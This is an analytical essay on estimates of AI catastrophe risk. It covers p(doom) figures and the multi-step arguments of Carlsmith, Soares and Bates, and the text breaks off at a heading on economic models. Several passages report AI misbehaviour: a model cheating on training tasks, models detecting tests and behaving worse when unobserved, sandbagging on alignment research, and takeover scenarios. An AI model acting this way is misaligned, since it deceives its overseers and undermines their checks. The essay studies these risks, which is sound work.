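Alexander gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks AI is already clever enough for most office work, since it can answer questions in quantum physics, but that it still gets confused, makes things up and works badly on its own. He thinks it is improving, though. AGI could come sooner if AI speeds up AI research, or later if computing power runs short around 2028. He calls the possible research speedup one of the biggest gaps in his model. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project and prefers Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo's.

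He then estimates how long several changes will take once AGI exists.

| Time from AGI until | 25% chance it is under | 50% chance it is under | 75% chance it is under |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | No estimate |
| AI beats top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could produce a century of technology in a year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
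| The point of no return | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

By these medians, AI will outdo human geniuses in most fields before it has taken over half of office work. Alexander expects AI to spread slowly because personal computers took about 20 years to reach most of the jobs they were useful for, and because he expects regulators to delay it. In the story he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, and superintelligence and the point of no return follow in the late 2030s or early 2040s. That would give people roughly a decade to use human-level AI on the alignment problem. His hopes depend heavily on this period, but he gives a 25% chance that it will last less than three years.

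### Adding up the bad outcomes

Alexander thinks that if companies worked on safety only as much as ordinary commercial incentives encourage, the first AI systems to cross the point of no return would have a 50% chance of wanting to eliminate humanity. Given the effort companies are actually making, he lowers this to 20%, which is also his p(doom). He also thinks p(doom) would be 20 percentage points lower with a very good alignment team that had years to work than with a mediocre team in a hurry.

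The 20% leaves out many disasters. If the first such systems do not eliminate humanity, Alexander sees "an additional 30% chance" that human potential suffers some other permanent loss. The AI might be partly misaligned or might serve a regime with abhorrent values, or a nuclear war or engineered disease might strike before superintelligence arrives. He introduces this estimate with an "if", so the 30% most naturally applies to the 80% of futures in which AI does not eliminate humanity:

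20% + (30% × 80%) = 20% + 24% = 44%

This leaves 56% for futures without a catastrophe. "Additional" could instead mean 30 more percentage points, which would make the total risk 50%, but the conditional wording makes that reading less likely.

The calculation assumes that AI systems that want to eliminate humanity will succeed, which is a fair approximation because these systems have already crossed the point of no return. If only half succeeded, elimination would account for 10%, the 30% would apply to the other 90%, and the total would be 37%.

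Alexander also gives a 40% chance that the world of 2100 will look like a utopia to its inhabitants, and a 20% chance that it would look like one to us as well.

| Outcome, from worst to best | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| AI eliminates humanity | 20% | 20% |
| Humanity permanently loses its potential in another way | 24% | 44% |
| Neither a catastrophe nor a utopia | 16% | 60% |
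| A utopia to its inhabitants but not to us | 20% | 80% |
| A utopia to its inhabitants and to us | 20% | 100% |

The running total passes 50% in the middle row, so Alexander's median future avoids catastrophe but isn't a utopia. Some futures in that row may be pleasant and others grim. He gives a 20% chance, for example, that AI creates an underclass lasting more than a generation. The rows may also overlap, which would make the middle row larger. A world of blissful people who have given up important parts of human life could be a utopia to them and also a permanent loss of potential. Someone with a p(doom) of 20% can therefore have a median outcome that is barely good.

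Alexander's p(doom) of 20% takes little account of a possible pause, although he gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed one before the point of no return. If a pause removed the danger completely, his p(doom) should fall to 12%. He keeps it at 20% because he expects a pause mainly to postpone the danger and thinks pauses are more likely in futures that would have gone well anyway. He believes the true figures with and without a possible pause are a few points either side of 20%, and he rounds both to 20%. He admits that he may be attached to a number that sounds neither too high nor too low.

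In 2023, Christiano estimated a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future, close to Alexander's 44%. But he put the chance of mass death caused by an AI takeover at 11%, compared with about 20% for Alexander. He estimated a 22% chance of an AI takeover, combining 15% for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later. He adds that a takeover may not lead to an objectively terrible future, though he expects it to be pretty bad on average. Most of the other 24 points of his 46% cover humanity driving itself crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments.

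### What other people's numbers measure

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is the best-known person with the good-median view. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), when asked for his p(doom), he said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and a 75% chance that they go "really, really well". Those figures leave no chance of a mixed future, so he was probably describing a general outlook. In June 2026 he put the chance that AI causes civilisation to collapse at 10 to 25%, according to Huxiu's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代* (2026), a Chinese report of an interview.

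Amodei's two long essays are more informative than the numbers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, about the benefits of AI, he rejects the label "doomer" and says he concentrates on risks because they are the only thing standing between humanity and a fundamentally positive future. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay about the dangers, he writes that humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully. His optimism, like Alexander's, depends on a serious effort.

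Other company heads have said similar things. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, but Axios quotes him as saying he thinks AI will most likely be good. Sundar Pichai of Google called himself optimistic but described the underlying risk as "actually pretty high".

Holden Karnofsky, a former head of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, clearly rejects near-certain doom, but his published numbers do not establish that his median outcome is good. In 2022 he considered how things might go if very powerful AI arrived soon, and had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of takeover below 10% or above 90%. In 2023 he argued that humanity had a "nontrivial" chance of avoiding takeover even if the AI safety field hardly grew and made no surprising discoveries. By nontrivial he meant more than 10%, a threshold far below even odds. Wiblin and Rodriguez (2025), in the podcast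 compilation *AGI disagreements and misconceptions*, describe one of his segments as explaining "how we probably won't all die from misaligned AI", but the wording may be theirs.

In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay from July 2026, Boaz Barak calls himself an optimist. He thinks it more likely than not that humanity will avoid the worst and that 2030 and the years after will be very good, but he gives no number.

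The philosopher William MacAskill told 80,000 Hours in March 2025 that he put existential risk from AI at 1 to 10%, which he considered optimistic among people who are really worried about AI. He repeated the figure in a comment on *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some second-hand accounts incorrectly give his estimate as 10 to 20%, probably because that figure appears in the same comment, where it concerns the pace of AI progress. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, companies will make three to five years of progress in one year, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance of a much larger acceleration.

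Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave 12% in a debate in August 2025.

### Dangers from people who control AI

Most of these people fear what humans will do with AI at least as much as what AI will do by itself. Amodei imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appearing around 2027, with 50 million minds that are each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and think ten times as fast as humans. It might have hostile aims of its own. If it followed orders instead, terrorists could use it to cause destruction, or a dictator could use it to seize power. Even if it were peaceful, it could cause mass unemployment or change the world too quickly for people to cope.

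Of the ways people might misuse AI, biology worries Amodei most. A person able to create a plague today usually has years of training, a good career and a lot to lose, but a disturbed loner who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill. Amodei fears AI will give the loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

Barak is less worried about cyberattacks, because he expects AI to help defenders more than attackers by making it cheap to fix software and monitor networks around the clock. He is less sure about biological weapons. If the arrival of AGI ends badly, he guesses that the cause will be a "hot mess", his term for a combination of problems that would be survivable separately.

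In his example, job losses turn the public against AI and slow data centre construction, so companies reserve scarce computing power for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and the US government restricts new models to national security and AI research. China starts a secret programme in response. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first, even though no AI intends to harm anyone.

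MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that the danger of a small group seizing power is about as important as an AI takeover. His larger concern is that humanity will survive and waste most of its potential. Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* illustrates this with made-up numbers. If humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future after survival would be only 10% as good as the best achievable one, then the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 points. Making the future as good as possible, without changing the risk of extinction, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large.

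The result depends on assuming that a surviving civilisation would achieve so little, and MacAskill acknowledges that the argument fails for someone with a very high p(doom). Like Robins, he thinks a future that would look like a utopia to people today could still fall far short of what was possible.

Buterin worries that people will lose their freedom, including to measures meant to protect them. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", which would provide safety without taking away individual freedom. Buterin hopes people can speed up defensive technologies ahead of dangerous ones, and he has built a policy programme around this. But defence may be very difficult in some areas. MacAskill thinks that with sufficiently advanced technology, releasing a biological weapon would be fairly easy and defending against it really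 hard.

### Friendly models

Researchers used to fear that nobody could teach a machine the full complexity of human values. Alexander thinks language models already seem to know these values, and that developers have a way to make models act on them. The method resembles training on human preferences, except that an AI judges the answers. He also points to research in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow way made it behave badly in many others. If models have learned a general distinction between good and evil, then training them to be good in some respects may improve the rest of their behaviour.

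Amodei has a similar reason for hope. He thinks pessimists wrongly assume that a powerful AI must pursue a single goal and treat everything else as a means to it. In his account, models learn many humanlike characters from human writing, and later training mostly selects among them. Anthropic therefore trains its model Claude on a "constitution", a document that describes the character Claude should have and explains why.

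But bad character can spread in the same way. Amodei describes an experiment in which Claude cheated on training tasks after researchers told it not to. It then took on the role of a bad person and misbehaved in other ways. The researchers solved the problem by telling it to cheat whenever it could, so that cheating no longer implied a bad character. Amodei suspects that training contains a vast number of such traps, and that developers may discover some too late.

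Friendly behaviour is also weak evidence if a model can recognise a test, as Amodei reports Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. When Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings to make it believe it was not being evaluated, it behaved worse.

Barak makes a narrower claim about current models, which he calls bounded misalignment. A model given task X may cheat at X or break an obvious rule to finish it, but it generally does not pretend to do X while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal Z. If this is right, developers can use one AI to monitor another, and add more monitors to catch more failures, because the AIs will not share a secret goal that leads them to cooperate against their users.

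Pessimists can reply that a model skilled at hiding Z would look like a model without it. Barak's answer is to monitor models throughout training and catch scheming when it first appears, before the models get good at it. He also cites an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, so models can already carry out long plans, yet he has not seen the scheming that pessimists expect from systems with that ability. But a model has little to gain from scheming on a geometry problem, so this is modest evidence about how it would behave if it could gain real power. Barak accepts that scheming may emerge in more capable systems.

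### Help from AI with alignment

Alexander lowers his estimate to 20% mainly because AI might solve the alignment problem before it becomes dangerous. In *My AI Opinions* he asks readers to imagine the least intelligent AI that could do this. A million top human researchers could probably solve the problem if they had centuries. Companies could run millions of copies of an AI at high speed, so an AI no smarter than those researchers might be enough. If such an AI exists before any AI that can take humanity past the point of no return, it can solve the problem in time.

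The argument depends on which ability AI develops first, and there are reasons to expect it to be the dangerous one. Companies train AI most heavily on valuable tasks with plenty of data and clear measures of success, whereas alignment partly involves difficult philosophical questions. A misaligned AI might also sandbag, deliberately failing at alignment work while pretending to try.

Alexander replies that companies already train AI to do machine-learning research, and that some of this skill should carry over. Some alignment research, such as interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), also has fairly objective measures of success. He thinks sandbagging would be harder than it sounds, because a misaligned AI would try to align its successor with its own aims, and so would have to do good research in secret while giving humans false results. Humans might catch it with lie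 detectors, or by offering one AI a reward for exposing another.

In the future he considers most likely, researchers and AI systems spend years in an arms race between better lie detectors and better ways of fooling them, and the detectors narrowly win, which he calls lucky. He also suspects that he is more hopeful than most people in AI safety because he does not understand the techniques well enough to see all their flaws.

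Barak describes the same race as a process that either corrects itself or gets steadily worse. As AI takes over more AI research, each generation of systems helps train the next, and he doubts that the amount of misalignment will stay exactly the same. If each generation had 10% less misalignment than the last, about a third of the original amount would remain after ten generations, while 10% more each time would leave about 2.6 times as much. Barak thinks developers can make misalignment shrink through effort and investment, without new discoveries.

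The outcome then depends on whether they can tell which path they are on. Training that removes only visible misbehaviour could mislead them about this. Barak accepts that growing misalignment could turn out badly for humanity.

### Many chances to succeed

Some people are hopeful because no single safety measure has to be perfect. Alexander compared safety measures to slices of Swiss cheese, which can block a threat together even though each has holes. Karnofsky made a similar comparison to a mosquito net, which may protect a sleeper even if it has many gaps. He expected society to handle AI badly, with companies ignoring good ideas and some of their staff behaving recklessly, but noted that many successful human projects look like disasters up close.

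If five safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, independently of one another, the chance that all five fail is only 1 in 32, or about 3%. But if there is also a 30% chance that one underlying problem defeats all five, such as models that can fool any test, the chance that all five fail rises to about 32%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the shared problem, so a sixth safeguard with the same weakness would hardly help.

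Amodei is an optimist, but he gives a reason to fear the second case. He points out that companies train their AI systems with broadly similar methods, and perhaps from only a few underlying models, so many of them could go wrong in the same way at once. This is a problem for the suggestion that many AI systems could keep each other in check by watching each other, as people do.

Karnofsky listed three common arguments for thinking that muddling through is hopeless. AI might become far more capable before anyone had built safe human-level systems, it might be impossible to build even a human-level system that lacks dangerous ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might do irreparable harm even if safe ones greatly outnumbered them. He considered each argument plausible but less than 50% likely to be right. Even so, if each had a 40% chance of being right and they were independent, there would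 be a 78% chance that at least one was right. Humanity might still survive in those cases, but its survival would depend much more on luck.

MacAskill wants people to try many partial solutions at once, which he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. In the discussion of *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he asked how anyone could be confident that all present work, help from future AI and any extra time gained would not be enough. A commenter asked in reply why anyone should be confident that they would be enough, and doubted that they would bring the risk of takeover below 50%.

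Both questions are fair, but Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that every combination of partial measures will almost certainly fail, while MacAskill needs to show only that some combinations have a reasonable chance of success. Showing that would be enough to cast doubt on near-certain doom, but not to establish that the risk is as low as 1 to 10%.

He also defends a figure that low on the grounds that almost nobody wants to die or lose control of their life. Forethought argues that a high existential risk would therefore require a major failure of rationality. Based on what Americans will pay to reduce other risks, the country should be willing to spend over $1 trillion to lower the chance that everyone dies by 0.1 percentage points. A warning shot could prompt some of this spending and draw attention to the risk. But a shared wish to survive helps only if people recognise the danger, and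 MacAskill accepts that the people in charge of superintelligence might be deluded about it or willing to gamble with their lives for more power.

### Whether even 10% is justified

Sceptics think all these estimates are too high or meaningless. There are no past AI takeovers from which to calculate a rate, so a figure such as 10% may be little more than a feeling expressed as a number. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, puts the probability below 0.01% and considers an asteroid more likely to wipe out humanity.

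The forecasters' own remarks give the sceptics some support. Christiano says that his numbers do not come from a calibrated model, and that only the 15% for takeover by systems humans build is even related to his job. He does not recommend deferring even to that one. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander refers to "fake numbers" when he estimates the dangers of a 30-year pause. He also gives a 66% chance that the arrival of superintelligence is closely connected with the universe being a simulation, though his only argument for this is philosophical. *Against If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* puts the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone at 2.6%, which is far more precise than the evidence allows. Its estimate for AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways is a looser "maybe about 8%".

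Axios reports that many people took Evan Hubinger's public warning in September 2026 as either a communications blunder or fear marketing for Anthropic. The company was then weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. A company may well have commercial reasons to publicise a danger, but Alexander and MacAskill do not run AI companies, and MacAskill's highest figure and Alexander's 20% both fall within the range Amodei gave in June.

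The lack of data is a better objection, but it is not a reason to prefer a low number. LeCun has no past cases to count either, and a probability below 0.01% is a much more confident claim than 10%. If he made 10,000 independent claims with that much confidence, he should expect to be wrong at most once. The lack of data is a reason not to make much of small differences between estimates, such as Buterin's 12% and Alexander's 20%.

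Amodei accepts that the sceptics may be right. In January 2026 he argued that governments should therefore start with limited rules, such as requiring companies to disclose what they know about risks, and go further if the evidence became stronger. By September he was more urgent. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We need to slow down."

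## Step-by-step calculations of the risk, and why they disagree

People often give a probability of catastrophe without showing how they reached it. A more transparent method is to list the steps that would lead to catastrophe, estimate how likely each one is if the earlier steps have happened, and multiply these probabilities. For example, if there is a 50% chance of rain and a 20% chance that rain would cancel a match, there is a 10% chance that rain cancels the match. People applying this method to AI have reached answers ranging from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

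### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known calculation, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), covers one kind of disaster, in which AI systems with flawed objectives take power from humans by 2070. The argument rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so capable planners will tend to seek it. Carlsmith focuses on what he calls APS ("advanced, planning, strategically aware") systems. These outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.

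| Premise, if the earlier ones are true | Carlsmith's probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some of the systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
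| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith is least confident in the third and fifth premises. On the third, he thinks training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that a system would need a rather specific set of motives to fake good behaviour. On the fifth, he points out that $1 trillion is the cost of about six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control, and that people might respond in time.

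He would add a percentage point or two for disasters that don't quite fit the premises. He also warns that his answer varies between 1% and 10% with his mood, and that using low and high guesses for every premise gives a range of about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% but gave no new numbers for the premises. Doubling the probability of the fifth premise to 80% would be enough for that change.

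These calculations multiply the probabilities of the steps, so modest disagreements about each step can become a large disagreement about the result. With six steps at 60% each, the risk of catastrophe is 0.6⁶, or just under 5%. At 80% each it is 26%, and at 90% it is 53%. Someone who gives each step 60% can therefore expect a good future, while someone who gives each step 90% thinks catastrophe is more likely than not, even though both consider every step likely.

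### Where the reviewers disagreed

Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, asked others to review the calculation and supply their own numbers. Twelve reviewers allowed it to publish their reviews. These reviewers include Kokotajlo, Lifland and Soares, the philosophers David Wallace and David Thorstad, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. The median of the twelve overall estimates is about 3%, but the average is about 17%, mostly because Soares gave at least 77% and Kokotajlo gave 65%.

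The columns of this table follow the order of the six premises.

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
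| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

Lifland agrees with Carlsmith about timing and whether losing power would be a catastrophe, but reaches a total almost six times as high. Most of the difference comes from the third and fifth premises, where Lifland's numbers are about double Carlsmith's. Aschenbrenner gives the third premise the same number as Carlsmith does, but thinks people could correct misbehaving systems fairly easily, with help from other AI, unless AI improved very suddenly or many systems worked together to deceive people for a long time. Aschenbrenner also thinks uncorrected systems would probably have only slightly wrong values, and perhaps better values than humans have.

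Wallace and the engineer both give 2%, but for nearly opposite reasons. Wallace doubts that anyone will build APS systems by 2070, while the engineer expects them but thinks people will react to early warnings before the damage becomes enormous. If both became certain that APS systems would be built by then, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's to only 2.5%. Wallace's low number is mainly a forecast about timing, so it is compatible with the long-horizon view. Timing matters less to the calculation than it did in 2021. Someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's current dates would put the first premise close to 100%, which would raise Carlsmith's original result from 5% to about 8%.

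Thorstad's estimate is so low because of two answers, 0.1% for the third premise and 0.5% for the fifth, which together divide the risk by 200,000. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of instrumental convergence, and that none of its leading defences establishes one. This is a good reason to be less confident that AI will seek power, but it does not by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1%, because a claim can be fairly likely even if nobody has established it.

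In 2023 a group of superforecasters also reviewed the calculation. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises, but only 25% to the fourth and 5% to the fifth, and put the overall risk at 1%. They thought it more likely than Carlsmith did that alignment would be hard, but much less likely that people would fail to contain the results.

### Whether the method makes the risk look too small

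Soares thinks Carlsmith's number is low partly because of the method. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people like to sound reasonably uncertain, so they tend to give each step a probability near 50%. Whatever the subject, multiplying six such steps gives about 1.6% and multiplying three gives 12.5%, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two.

Soares found a weaker form of the same effect in his own answers. His probabilities for a three-step version of the argument multiply to 77%, but his quick guesses for the six-step version multiply to 69%. Kokotajlo's six answers multiply to about 44%, below his overall estimate of 65%.

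People call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The usual example is the statistician Nate Silver's forecast of Donald Trump's chances of winning the 2016 Republican nomination. Silver listed the stages Trump would have to survive. If Trump survived the early ones because he was a much better campaigner than expected, he was likely to survive the later ones too.

The steps to an AI catastrophe may have a common cause in the same way. Suppose there is an even chance that humanity is competent at handling AI. If it is, each of six steps towards disaster has a 30% chance, and if it isn't, each has a 90% chance. Each step then looks 60% likely on its own, and someone who multiplies the six 60% figures together gets just under 5%. The true risk is the average of 0.3⁶ and 0.9⁶, which is about 27%.

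Multiplication still works here if the person estimates each step's probability assuming the earlier steps have happened. If the first step has happened, humanity is probably not competent, so the chance of the second rises to 75%. The chances of the later steps rise to 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%, and the six probabilities multiply to 27%. Carlsmith asks for this kind of conditional probability, but admits that it is hard to fully imagine the earlier premises being true.

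His total can also be too low because it leaves out other routes to disaster. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or release one by accident. People might also use obedient AI to cause a catastrophe, which the calculation deliberately excludes. Lifland put the risk from Carlsmith's scenario at 30% and the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35 to 40%. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that missing routes account for most of the risk of AI seizing power, since in almost any such scenario someone has to build the systems and humans have to lose control of them.

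### Survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right

Soares also argues that Carlsmith breaks the wrong outcome into steps. In Carlsmith's calculation, catastrophe requires every premise to be true, so humanity survives if any one of them is false. Soares thinks survival is the outcome that requires several things to be true at once. In an example from the same comments, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who take alignment seriously and are good at it. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these give a 22.5% chance of survival. These probabilities seem as moderate as Carlsmith's, but they imply that catastrophe is by far the most likely outcome.

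He gives a longer list of requirements for avoiding ruin in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), where he puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. A leading organisation has to have a workable plan for using AGI to protect the world, and enough time to carry it out. Researchers have to foresee every lethal problem, mostly without an AGI to study. The organisation has to tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and keep its technology from leaking. Several of these requirements depend on the argument that humanity gets only one try.

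Multiplying a list like this can make survival look too unlikely, for the same reason that Carlsmith's list can make catastrophe look too unlikely. Soares accepts this, saying that if humanity is competent enough to meet one requirement, it is more likely to meet the others, so the chance of survival is higher than the product. He remains pessimistic because he thinks humanity has shown very little competence, and cites the American government's early response to COVID.

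Readers pointed out other gaps. One wrote that the list takes for granted that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares who helped edit the post, replied that evolution never selected humans for scientific ability, so a machine designed for science should easily surpass them. He cited AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself in about three days to play Go better than any human. But Go, unlike taking over the world, has fixed rules that a machine can practise against. Another reader objected that the list leaves out the possibility of warning shots leading to a huge effort to prevent disaster.

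Someone who cautiously gives every step a 60% chance would get a 5% chance of catastrophe from a six-step list like Carlsmith's, and a 5% chance of survival from a six-step list like Soares's. Carlsmith answers in his replies that arguments differ in how many separate things they really need. A prediction that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark eats you needs several unlikely things to happen. He thinks the AI argument needs at least three separate claims: that powerful AI arrives, that aligning it is hard, and that people fail and die as a result.

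He also doubts that survival requires everything on Soares's short list, because people might solve an easy alignment problem in less than 20 years, or without especially good researchers. This criticism seems fair, since Soares says that some of his requirements can substitute for others, and each substitute adds another way to survive, as in Alexander's Swiss cheese comparison.

The two lists also suit different ideas of success. Lifland complained that Carlsmith's premises are about whether humanity avoids a particular catastrophe by a particular date, when humanity needs to reach a state where a later catastrophe is very unlikely. The researcher Katja Grace thinks that standard is too strict, because the world has hardly ever been safe in that sense.

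### Bates's uncertain steps

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Alex Bates, whose background is in health economics, studied what happens when people are unsure of the numbers they multiply. Bates wrote the paper for a 2022 contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The fund had put the chance of catastrophe at 15% if AGI was invented, and had given 3% as an example of an estimate that would greatly change its plans.

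Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, using questions based on Carlsmith's premises. The questions assumed that someone invents AGI, and a separate step excluded disasters that people cause on purpose. Multiplying the average answers for each step gives a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations. Each simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. About half the simulations gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more.

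The results bunch at the low end because a very low answer has more effect than a very high one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% would not raise that. If people's answers to a question range from 1% to 99%, many random combinations will include at least one very low number. A few will include only high numbers, and these pull the average risk far above the typical risk.

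The simulations averaged around 15%, but Bates's essay gives their geometric mean, 1.6%, as its best estimate. A geometric mean is calculated by multiplying the results together and taking a root. For example, the geometric mean of 0.1% and 40% is 2%, while their ordinary average is about 20%.

Critics objected that 1.6% is the wrong number to bet on. If half of 1,000 planets had a 0.1% risk of catastrophe and the other half had a 40% risk, about 200 would suffer one, so someone who didn't know which kind of planet they lived on should put their risk at 20%. Geometric averaging has some support when several forecasters disagree, because forecasts combined in a similar way have been accurate. But most of Bates's simulations mix answers from different people, so they don't represent any actual forecaster's view.

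Nearly all of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from using a different kind of average. Random sampling cannot explain it, because when the answers for each step are picked independently, the average of the products is the same as the product of the averages.

Bates adapted the method from Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, who had used it to explain why humans see no alien civilisations. The essay quotes an example by Scott Alexander in which God flips a coin and creates ten billion civilisations if it lands heads and none if tails. The average is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to find none. The method works for aliens because the average is a number of civilisations, while the question is how likely it is that there are none. For AI, the question is how likely catastrophe is, and the average of the possible risk levels is already that probability.

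Bates cares more about the other main result, that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3%. This result does not depend on the choice of average, but it barely holds in the main simulation. When Bates used answers from just the 14 respondents who described themselves as experts, or used adjusted numbers from Carlsmith and his reviewers, only 35 to 40% of the simulations gave a risk below 3%.

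Bates also admits that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". It samples each answer separately, so it almost never reproduces a respondent who is pessimistic about every step. It also leaves out deliberate misuse, which many respondents feared. On average, respondents gave a 37.5% chance that someone would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task. Bates does not find even 1.6% reassuring, and would think very hard before donating bone marrow to a stranger at that risk of death.

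### Two different medians

Bates's claim that the risk is probably below 3% is about the median of possible risk levels, while the good-median view is about the median of possible futures. A person can be optimistic by one measure and much less so by the other.

Suppose someone gives a 51% chance that alignment is easy and the risk of catastrophe is only 2%, and a 49% chance that it is hard and the risk is 90%. Their median risk level is 2%, but their overall probability of catastrophe, or p(doom), is 0.51 × 2% + 0.49 × 90%, which is about 45%. They can truthfully say that humanity is probably in a low-risk situation, even though their median future may not be good.

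A person's p(doom) can also be lower than their median risk level. If someone gives a 51% chance that the risk is 60% and a 49% chance that it is zero, their median is 60%, but their p(doom) is about 31%.

A risk level makes most sense as the probability a person would give after learning some important fact, such as how hard alignment is. Bates wants people to look for such facts and thinks the most useful one is whether humans could contain an AI that was trying to take over. The average estimate of the chance that containment would fail was 57% among all respondents and 76% among self-described experts. This question accounted for most of the difference between the two groups' risk estimates.

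### What the arithmetic cannot settle

Anyone making such a calculation also has to choose its steps. In a 2023 talk meant to help people make their own guesses, Grace started from the enormous amount of new thinking that AI will do, instead of from Carlsmith's premises, and asked how much of that thinking would work towards bad futures.

She guessed that AI systems with goals of their own would do 28% of this thinking, could direct half of it towards those goals, and would have bad goals half the time, which gives 7%. She guessed that such systems would also gain control of about a fifth of the thinking done by AI without goals. If half of that serves bad ends, it adds another 7%, for a total of about 14%. When she allowed for uncertainty in her guesses, more thinking went towards bad futures than good ones in 27% of cases. She lowered this to 18% because AI systems with different bad goals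 might work against one another, and because humans might still own most of the money and property. After adding other dangers, she ended at 19%.

Grace told the audience not to pay much attention to the number, since she might change it the next day. She accepted that her method probably commits the multiple-stage fallacy, but guessed that this did not matter much. Her answer depends mainly on judgments she cannot check by multiplying probabilities, such as how often AI will have bad goals. Some people expect bad goals because few of the many possible goals are good. Grace replied that very few possible arrangements of metal are cars, yet people build cars.

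The people who make these estimates may also be unrepresentative. Carlsmith notes that the friends and colleagues he discusses AI with most already worry about it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts least familiar with safety research were also the least concerned. They may be less worried because they don't know the arguments, or they may have found the arguments unconvincing and not studied them further.

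Bensinger thinks many AI researchers are calm for reasons that have little to do with any estimate of the risk. In his account, they wait for an unmistakable alarm that may never come, assume that AGI will resemble familiar systems, and think of human extinction as an abstract idea instead of the deaths of people they know. He says they also confuse cautious predictions with cautious decisions, and he uses Yudkowsky's example of a toll bridge to explain the difference. A cautious revenue forecaster assumes that half as many drivers as expected will use the bridge, but a cautious engineer designs it to hold ten times as many.

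This helps explain why two people who both say 10% may behave very differently, but it does not show that 10% is too low. A reader of Bensinger's account suggested, more favourably to the researchers, that they distrust long abstract arguments when there is little direct evidence. If so, a researcher may write 10% on a questionnaire without having a settled belief about the risk. Such a researcher would reject both Carlsmith's and Soares's calculations, and would want evidence from real AI systems before changing course. Bensinger replies that a bridge engineer cannot wait for the heavy trucks to arrive before deciding how strong to make the bridge.

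## Economic and decision models: how much risk a likely good outcome can justify

Caution about AI could mean giving up or postponing great wealth and cures for deadly diseases. Someone who expects a good future but sees a 10% chance of ruin has to decide whether those benefits are worth the risk. Economists and philosophers have built simple mathematical models of this choice. In these models, the highest risk of extinction worth accepting ranges from well under 1% to 97%, depending mostly on what people stand to gain from AI and which people count.

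### Wealth against the risk of extinction

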